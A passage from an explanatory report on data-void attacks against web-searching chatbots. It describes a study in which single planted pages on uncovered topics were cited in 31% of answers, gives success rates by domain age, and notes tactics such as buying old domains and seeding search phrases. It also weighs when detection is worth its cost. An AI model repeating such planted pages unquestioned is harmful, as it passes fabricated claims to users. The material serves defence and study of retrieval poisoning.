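Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this directly. They invented 56 narratives on topics with little or no existing coverage, published one web page for each, and waited 25 days. One page gave reasons why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. They then asked three chatbots about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. An attack succeeded if the answer used, cited or listed the page, which happened 31% of the time. The result depended mostly on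 where the page was:

| Site hosting the page | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | ChatGPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New domain, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New domain, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row resembles NPR's result, in which ChatGPT often cited recently registered sites and Gemini never did. The chatbots' versions may have differed and Gemini refused some of NPR's questions, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Gemini's advantage would disappear once an operator bought an old domain.

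Users could do little to protect themselves. Wording a question sceptically had no clear effect on whether the planted page appeared, although it made warnings more common. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a page expressed any doubt about it. Adding two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the rate at which the page appeared in ChatGPT's answers from 29% to 39%, so the page's operator gains by teaching people what to search for.

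These are rates of appearance for questions that already contained the planted idea. A person who asked which small aircraft are easiest to see might never encounter the page. Guerra and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone believed the answers, and they left the study of multi-page campaigns to future work.

Detecting coordination is of limited use when a single page can succeed. If one page fills a data void, there is no group to find, no other passage to outvote it, and nothing for a fact-checker to compare it with. The agent can still notice that all its information on the topic comes from one source. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines flag searches that hit a data void and pass the warning to chatbots. This warning would be more specific than the one that failed in Usman's test, but the chatbot would still have to act on it.

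### Where detection is worth its cost

The evidence doesn't support running an expensive detector on every question. Reliable sources outnumber planted ones on most widely covered topics, and Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda links in answers about the claims that major outlets had debunked. They also warn that exaggerating the threat can lower trust in honest media and help propagandists justify their budgets.

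Ordinary political communication would also cause false alarms. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which models reproduced a party's position more coherently when campaign material, official records and news coverage framed it the same way. Parties have always openly sought consistent framing, so a detector that treated it as manipulation would penalise the better-organised party.

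But attacks are more likely on some topics than an average over all questions suggests. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, only about one in 200 of CoordGuard's alerts would be real, as calculated earlier. If they targeted half the questions on a topic, about 84% of the alerts on that topic would be real. NPR's test suggests that campaign material can reach half the answers about particular races, though a detector built for such a network would have to compare sites across questions.

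A developer can therefore reserve the slower checks for questions where reliable sources are scarce, someone gains from a particular answer, and a mistake would be expensive. The choice between two little-known valve suppliers meets all three conditions. Before a large order, the purchasing agent should at least look up when the sites it relies on first appeared and whether anyone independent of the supplier has tested the valve.
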